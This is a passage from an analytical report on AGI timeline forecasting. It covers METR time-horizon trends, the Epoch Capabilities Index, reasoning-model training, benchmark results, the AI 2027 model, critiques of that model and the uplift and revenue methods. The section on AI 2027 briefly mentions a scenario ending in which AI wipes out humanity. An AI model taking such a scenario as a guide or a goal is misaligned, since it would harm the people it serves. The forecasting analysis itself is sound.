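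Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated this gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He had no METR measurements for the models, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. For the best models on 1 September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

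The larger pair of ratios looks too high. A 50% horizon of 40 hours normally goes with an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times twelve minutes, so METR's November results fit the smaller ratios better. A 40-fold gap is consistent with METR's view, since it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, but it means the chart doesn't describe what AI can do in an office. If horizons on real work grew at the same rate as METR's, the gap would delay any given milestone by about 19 months.

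Naam argues that AI's time horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's trend. He found that OpenAI's real-work horizon rose far less from June to October than the trend would predict. If that continued, real-work horizons would lag further behind the trend every month. But the trend predicts only about one doubling in four months, and a change in the kind of work employees gave the AI could hide a doubling over such a short period.

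METR has begun to test judgement directly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days to test it on five tasks, one of which used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. The November update included two judgement tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers judged. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful.

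The models had still improved. METR rated designs from the newest ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with a total of zero useful designs, unless the bar was lower than being useful to METR, and Faisal's article says that no model cleared it. Whether or not any did, the grades can't be extrapolated as hours can, because they aren't numerical and so can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

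Designing a good test is similar to choosing an experiment, so these results matter for forecasts of AI that does its own research. They are limited, though, because the judges were a few METR employees assessing designs for their own use, who may be stricter than researchers elsewhere or have different tastes. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

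### Which horizon would be AGI

The date depends heavily on which horizon the forecaster counts as AGI, a choice that METR's measurements don't settle. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026:

| Horizon chosen | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 1 | December 2026 | April 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
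| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11 | December 2029 | Early 2033 |

Cotra has given an argument for something like the top row, which may look absurdly low. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and one that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces that people can do in parallel. If that were true of all long projects, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

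Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into separate pieces would fully work. People do better work when they understand the whole project, and dividing six months of work into pieces that people can do without that understanding might itself take two months. She thinks it could still work for a surprisingly large share of software projects. Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would give a much lower figure for work that is easy to divide.

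The argument for a much higher threshold is that some work can't be divided. Cotra's example is a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. A forecaster who thinks AGI must be able to do this would choose one of the lower rows, and might doubt that a horizon measured on software tasks is relevant, however long it is.

Even the longest horizon in the table would not meet LEAP's definition of AGI, because METR's tasks cover only a few technical fields and set no limit on cost. A model could complete year-long programming projects and still be unreliable at negotiating a contract or deciding which patients to see first. Conversely, a company might replace most of its office staff with a model whose horizon was only a month, if few of their tasks took longer than that. The chart could show which threshold was right only after someone had built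 a system that people agreed was AGI and METR had measured its horizon.

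## How reasoning models changed the trend

METR's doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts later, and progress on several other measures of AI capability also sped up around 2024. The most likely cause is a new way of training and running language models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Trend lines drawn before then did not reflect its effect. For about a year afterwards, forecasters could not tell whether it had caused a one-time jump in capability or a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

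### What OpenAI changed

Before o1, AI companies improved language models mainly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also used some reinforcement learning, mostly to make models helpful and polite, with people's ratings as the reward.

For o1, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning. The model writes out a long attempt at, say, a maths problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one. If the model gets two of 16 attempts right, training makes text like those two more likely and text like the other 14 less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution or read the attempts, so a company can repeat the process on a huge number of problems. But the tasks have to be verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result. The model also learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

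Reasoning models also spend more computation on each answer. They learn to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and they usually do better when they can write more. Models reached the length limit on the FrontierMath benchmark so often that in November 2025 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* raised it tenfold, to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran something close to a controlled test of reasoning training. It built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as the ordinary model V3 and released the two less than a month apart. Estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply that the reasoning training took about 18% as much computation as V3 had. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and V3 scores 133.1, a gap of 6.6 points, which is about what the best models had been gaining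 in a year. R1 gained much less on METR's software tasks. Its time horizon was 27 minutes against V3's 18, which is about four months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time, and the error ranges overlap heavily.

Reasoning training therefore gave forecasters a second source of growth, on top of pretraining. It could also grow much faster at first, because it initially used very little computation. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes one. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 units to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100.

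### The measured break

The ECI estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In Epoch AI's version for individual maths questions, the chance that a model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. Harder questions keep the scale informative after models have mastered the easy ones. To fix the ECI's units, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

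Epoch AI's first analysis of the break used 149 models released up to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two connected straight lines, testing 5,000 possible dates for the point where they met. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave speed-ups ranging from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

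The date is puzzling because it falls five months before o1, and even the 90% range for the join, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before o1's release. Progress may have sped up before reasoning models, but the early date could also result from requiring the two lines to meet. If capability jumped in September 2024 and then climbed faster, two joined lines could not reproduce the jump, so the steeper line would have to start earlier to make up the difference. Epoch AI's update of September 2026 allows a check, because it fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The lines are 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview and, traced backwards, cross in early February 2024. The older method would therefore probably have found a break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until o1.

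Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, then scored each on how well it predicted the next six months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and a combined maths index, the best predictor was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump at the start and a slope two to three times that of the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. All these curves give similar forecasts for six months ahead but very different ones for five years ahead, so the analysis can't settle a long-range date. It also can't isolate the cause of the acceleration, because companies increased reinforcement learning and computation per answer at about the same time.

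By September 2026, the record ECI score was rising by 14 points a year along the reasoning line, against 6 along the old one. Extending the lines shows how much the change of slope mattered:

| Assumption | ECI in September 2024 | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 133 | 145 |
| One-off jump, then the old slope | 137 | 150 |
| Jump and a steeper slope | 137 | 165 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at its release in September 2026, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If reasoning models had caused only a one-time jump, the best model that month would have been at the level GPT-5 had reached 13 months earlier.

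Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, when the reasoning line was at 168. Some of that six-point lead probably comes from scores being re-estimated, since the newsletter listed Astra at 169, three points above its launch score. On September's scale, Fable 5.2 would score about 171, which is above the line but within Epoch AI's 90% range of 164 to 174.

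The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point. A point near 165 may not represent the same improvement as a point near 130, so "more than twice as fast" depends partly on the scale. Time horizons have a more concrete unit, and their growth also sped up.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, began in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The next three scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the notes on the original test and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

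| Model | Released | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The rise from 38% to 87.8% in three months is partly due to the correction. Epoch AI repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 were among the 48 private problems and were unsolvable as written, GPT-5.4 Pro correctly answered 18 of only 29 sound problems, or 62%. Astra, which scored 97.6%, missed one of the corrected test's 41 private problems.

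OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen 28 of the original 48 private problems, which raises the suspicion that its models trained on them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The difference could be due to chance, but training on the 28 problems would be expected to raise the score on them, not lower it.

Steady improvement can produce a rise as abrupt as the one from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Under the formula above, each equal gain in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, so its score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A straight line through the scores at launch and in November 2025 would have predicted about 48% for September 2026. A line through the logarithm of the odds would have predicted about 84%, which is much closer to the result, although it relies on a launch score of only two or three solved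 problems.

### One jump or a steeper line

In early 2025 the few available results fitted either a one-off jump or a change of slope. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every seven months, and that a new method either multiplies them by four once or shortens the doubling time to four months:

| Months after the change | Old trend | Fourfold jump, then the old trend | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
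| 12 | 3-fold | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 | 6-fold | 24-fold | 23-fold |
| 24 | 11-fold | 43-fold | 64-fold |
| 48 | 116-fold | 464-fold | 4,096-fold |

A one-time fourfold jump equals two doublings, so it brings every later point on the old trend forward by 14 months, while faster doubling brings later points forward by increasing amounts. Yet after 18 months the two produce almost the same result, and METR's error ranges often span a factor of four or more. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to look at progress throughout the period as well as the latest result, and that progress was uneven.

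On today's ECI scale, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and the full o1 scored 142.7 that December, a rate of 23 points a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record in March 2025, but the rate since o1 was only 7 points a year, close to the old trend. About two weeks later, OpenAI's o3 raised the record by more than two points. From o3 in April to GPT-5 Pro in October, the rate was again about 7 points a year. Anyone measuring progress during either slow period had good reason to think the jump was over.

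The choice of doubling time moved long-range dates by years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025, which is 11 doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year. AI would reach that level in mid-2031 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in late 2028 if it doubled every four.

### Greenblatt moves later, Todd splits the difference

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. If companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and it worked well, he thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by about August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and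 by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he thought the data were consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by progress closer to the historical rate, and he expected doublings of about 170 days for the next two years. He also took 2025 as evidence that AI had not levelled off soon after GPT-4, which made him more confident of fast progress over a longer period. The very early dates lost most of the probability because they had depended on a surge that did not come.

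A reader of the post replied that Greenblatt might be reading too much into GPT-5. If OpenAI had designed it to be cheap to run, it was a poor guide to what the company could build. Progress over the following year supports this objection. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks at the start of 2028, which implies one week in mid-2027. Astra reached about a week in September 2026, roughly ten months ahead of that schedule. This doesn't make his 15% estimate wrong, since the deadline is still two years away and full automation of research is a much harder milestone.

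Todd argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and better software for running agents would all keep improving AI through 2028. He was less sure how fast, which is why his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new, faster one. By the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster trend, a few months after Greenblatt had moved toward the slower one.

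Forecasting the midpoint between two trends limits the size of the error but makes some error almost certain. In the example above, the midpoint between an 11-fold and a 64-fold gain, measured in doublings, is a 26-fold gain, which is wrong by a factor of about 2.4 whichever trend holds. Someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely should give a forecast with two peaks, one near 11 and one near 64, rather than a single number.

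The same argument resumed in spring 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but that outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version put it on trend. He thought a lasting acceleration was less plausible than a fluke or an unusually large amount of training computation, which would bring later progress forward without making it faster.

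Todd also said that if Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, its 80% time horizon should be around six hours. METR measured just over three hours. The next two record-holders on the ECI were within two points of the existing trend line, which also counts against a second break in the trend that spring.

### Whether the faster pace will last

Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggested that the acceleration may be temporary because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Epoch AI's estimates lend this some support. They put the computation used for o3's reinforcement learning at about 10% of that used for its pretraining in April 2025, while a slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 that July implied 100%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning greatly increases the total computation. Grok 4's ECI score was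 also no higher than o3's, though a comparison between two companies' models can't isolate the effect of one method. Greenblatt suggested that further reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model may give diminishing returns.

The record ECI score rose 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 15 a year. Progress therefore didn't slow after the middle of 2025, as it should have if cheap early scaling had been the main cause of the faster pace. This is strong evidence against an early end to the trend, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because companies were also buying far more computing power and can't increase that spending at the same rate forever.

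The evidence is more divided on whether skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to other work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their recent training on work under such tight limits. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. It also warned that its other three measures focus heavily on maths and programming, where results are easy to check.

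OpenAI's own figures for two models released about two months apart show uneven gains:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench, professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

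Scores hardly moved on the design, health and life-science tests. Judging design quality is subjective, and another AI model grades the HealthBench answers, so these results fit the argument that skills transfer poorly. AutomationBench is a partial exception, because Astra more than doubled the earlier score on this test of professional work. AI has also improved fast at the strategy video game Slay the Spire, where each run is clearly won or lost. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

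Epoch AI has also given models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Because no model passed, this result can't show how quickly models are approaching that standard, and METR did see improvement on its own judgement tasks. Still, models that have nearly exhausted the hardest maths benchmark, which Epoch AI runs, can't yet do its employees' work.

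The post-2024 trend is therefore the natural starting point for forecasting an Automated Coder, because programs can largely check its work. LEAP's definition of AGI is much broader, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate for work that is hard to grade, where the evidence so far suggests slower progress.

### Allowing for the next new method

A forecast that extends today's trend assumes that no new method will change the slope again. Other forecasts assume that new methods will keep arriving at a steady rate. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that most of the ways he could see AI automating all AI research before 2028 involved a breakthrough large enough to disrupt the trend, so his probability for that date depended on how often he expected such breakthroughs.

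One example is weak evidence of how often such breaks occur. If reasoning training was the only break of its kind in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, and such breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 90% range for that rate runs from one every 68 years to about four every three years. A forecaster who picks a figure within this range is relying mostly on judgement.

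The uncertainty matters more for distant dates. If new methods of this importance arrive once every 20 years on average, there is a 90% chance that none will appear in the next two years, so someone forecasting AGI in 2028 can nearly ignore them. But there is only a 30% chance that none will appear before 2050. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2050 because today's methods are too slow also has to explain why a better method would not lead to AGI sooner.

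Forecasters who assume a steady supply of breakthroughs can easily count them twice. METR's seven-month doubling time covers six years in which researchers repeatedly found better ways to train models, so extending that trend already assumes they will keep finding them. Adding a further speedup for a new breakthrough is justified only if it would be larger than the improvements that produced the trend.

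## Models that calculate an arrival date

Extending a trend gives the right date only if its causes continue at the same rate. Some forecasters therefore model those causes separately, estimating how much computing power companies will buy, how fast researchers will find better algorithms, and how much AI will speed up that research. They also estimate how much progress AGI requires, then calculate the year in which total progress reaches that amount.

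### From the brain to effective compute

The earliest of these models compared computers with the brain. Moravec estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and forecast when computers would match it. In 1999 he moved his date from 2010 to 2040. Around the same time, Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Neither has changed his date since, according to the review of these forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

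In a 2020 report known as "biological anchors", Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She then forecast when a company could afford to train one as computation got cheaper and algorithms improved. She gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra combined the two kinds of progress in one quantity, effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation raises effective compute tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run uses 10^26 operations, AGI needs 10^31 at today's efficiency, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. AGI is then five years away. A requirement a thousand times higher adds only three years,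 but if the requirement stays at 10^31 and effective compute grows about threefold a year, the wait doubles to ten years.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE added a feedback loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute AI needs to do 20% of them, and then all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more. Davidson's original settings gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

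### How much comes from algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

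To turn these statements into a percentage, we need a growth rate for training compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms added a sixfold gain, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, and algorithms would account for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If the largest training runs stopped growing, algorithms would account for all of it. That may be close to what happened in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure.

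The split between algorithms and compute affects timelines because AI can speed up the search for better algorithms much sooner than it can speed up the construction of chip factories. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A model that treats algorithms and compute as independent will therefore overstate how far progress could continue without more chips.

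### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in early 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The US and China race each other and cut corners on safety, and in one of the two endings AI wipes out humanity. The story follows the path its authors thought most likely, but Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures the authors considered possible.

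*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is a separate calculation, published to show that 2027 was plausible. It estimates when a company would build a "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone than an Automated Coder. To reach this milestone, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

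Their simpler method starts from the 15-minute 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The two authors disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks: Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work and Lifland ten years. They also allowed for two main kinds of growth, one with a constant doubling time and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With those median inputs, and before any speedup from AI, the waits are:

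| Growth | To 1.5 months (10 doublings) | To 10 years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added a few months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up research along the way. Their published medians come from many runs of the model with randomly drawn inputs.

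The second method, which they preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The company FutureSearch supplied a third set of estimates:

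| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmark-and-gaps method | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | Not used | 2032 | 2033 |

FutureSearch used the same framework but got a date four or five years later because its forecasters estimated larger gaps. For example, they thought AI would take 18 months to learn to work without ready-made tests, while Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which discusses the FutureSearch estimates, points to the difficulty of dividing even one project among a team of agents and combining their work. It also warns that working within a framework makes it hard to consider every factor, which may be why all three forecasters' overall dates are later than most of their calculated ones.

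### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* after going through the model's code. The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

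titotal also showed how little the data constrained the choice of curve. Two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. A set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates from 2026 to 2035, plus one in which superhuman coders never arrived. Another complaint concerned a widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s time-horizon forecast, which the authors had drawn to give a rough idea of the model rather than generated from it.

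The AI Futures Project replied in December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon, as the nanosecond test does, should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. That is a fair answer, but it makes the date depend almost entirely on the first doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for that was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away.

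The group argues that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The argument is sound under that definition, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. He agreed that the curve, which the model had applied to tasks as short as 15 minutes, was too aggressive for tasks shorter than that range of weeks to months.

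Later measurements haven't settled which curve fits better. In the roughly fourteen months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos, the 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to just over three hours, or 3.6 doublings. The model's constant doubling time would give 3.1 doublings over that period and its accelerating curve 3.5, again before any speedup from AI. The difference between the curves is much smaller than METR's margin of error, even though they reach a ten-year horizon three years apart.

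titotal's most concrete success was a bug. To check the model, titotal ran it backwards and found it implied that AI research in early 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put the speedup from AI at 3–30%. The code was raising the speedup too quickly between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. If AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 now and by 8.5 at the end, the authors had intended a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

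Together, the corrections to the time-horizon method, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid both critics $500 but argued that the model was not "bad", because people must make decisions that depend on AGI timelines, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This argument supports publishing the model, but it gives no reason to trust the median to within a year or two. The original 80% range, from 2025 to 2039, held up much better than the median.

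### The AI Futures Model

The group's new model of December 2025 divides progress into three stages:

1. AI gets better at coding until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.
2. It acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone.
3. It improves itself with no further need of human researchers.

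At each step, the same equations calculate the amount of research from human labour, AI labour and the computing power available for experiments. This research makes algorithms more efficient. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, which makes AI more useful in the next step. Extra coders help less and less, because a company with unlimited coders still has to wait for chips to run its experiments.

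The first stage still depended on METR's chart, which the group used to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. Research taste matters most in the later stages. In the group's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months if each took 20% longer than the last, but only 17 months if each took 30% less time. So even if the AC date is right, the time from an AC to AI that beats experts at everything is very uncertain.

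With median inputs, the new model gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. This change came less from new data than from the group's new way of modeling how AI speeds up research. Lifland then added roughly a year and a half to his AC date, mostly to account for mistakes he hadn't found yet and possible shortages of training data. Later corrections to the *AI 2027* model had justified a similar adjustment he made there.

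### One forecaster, two changed inputs

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had adopted METR's version 1.1, added new models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

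The group didn't report how much each change mattered, but a plain extrapolation gives some idea. These are the waits from April's record 80% horizon of an hour and a half, using working years of 2,000 hours:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 year | 57 months | 42 months |

Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the arrival date forward by six to nine months. The shorter doubling time brings it forward by 16 to 18 months because it applies to every doubling. This fits Lifland's revision, which was at least as large as Kokotajlo's even though the update reports no change in Lifland's requirement. The full model gives earlier dates than the table because its doublings get shorter over time.

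Kokotajlo based the one-year requirement on his judgment that a system like Opus 4.6 was closer to replacing programmers than its time horizon implied, not on a measurement. He also used Opus 4.6 as a new data point and as a reason to shorten the doubling time. Each use can be justified, but together they made the forecast depend heavily on a single model, whose 50% horizon METR could only narrow to between 5 and 66 hours.

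### Extrapolating uplift

By August the group had grown dissatisfied with time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

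An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the simplest version of this method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If U₀ is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an AC arrives and D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and 20x for an AC. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

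| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

All these figures come from the group's own discussion of the evidence. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4x in an internal survey in April. The 1.04x figure is the low end of a METR study. Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound because METR thinks developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The full model gives an uplift of 32x at an AC, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20x because the model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

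The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. If employees always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still right, but a small error in the first survey can change it a lot. If the true uplift at the first survey had been 1.5x, the gain would have risen only sixfold. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed that uplift was growing more slowly.

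Uplift's main advantage over time horizons is that forecasters disagree less about the value that has to be reached. In 2025 Lifland's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years, or nearly 14 doublings. A similarly generous range for uplift, from 10x to 100x, covers just over three. But uplift is much harder to measure than time horizons, so using it moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the calculation to the start.

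### Extrapolating revenue

The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. In December 2025 the group had tried a crude version, calculating that if AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is roughly the size of the world economy, and few trends hold when extrapolated that far.

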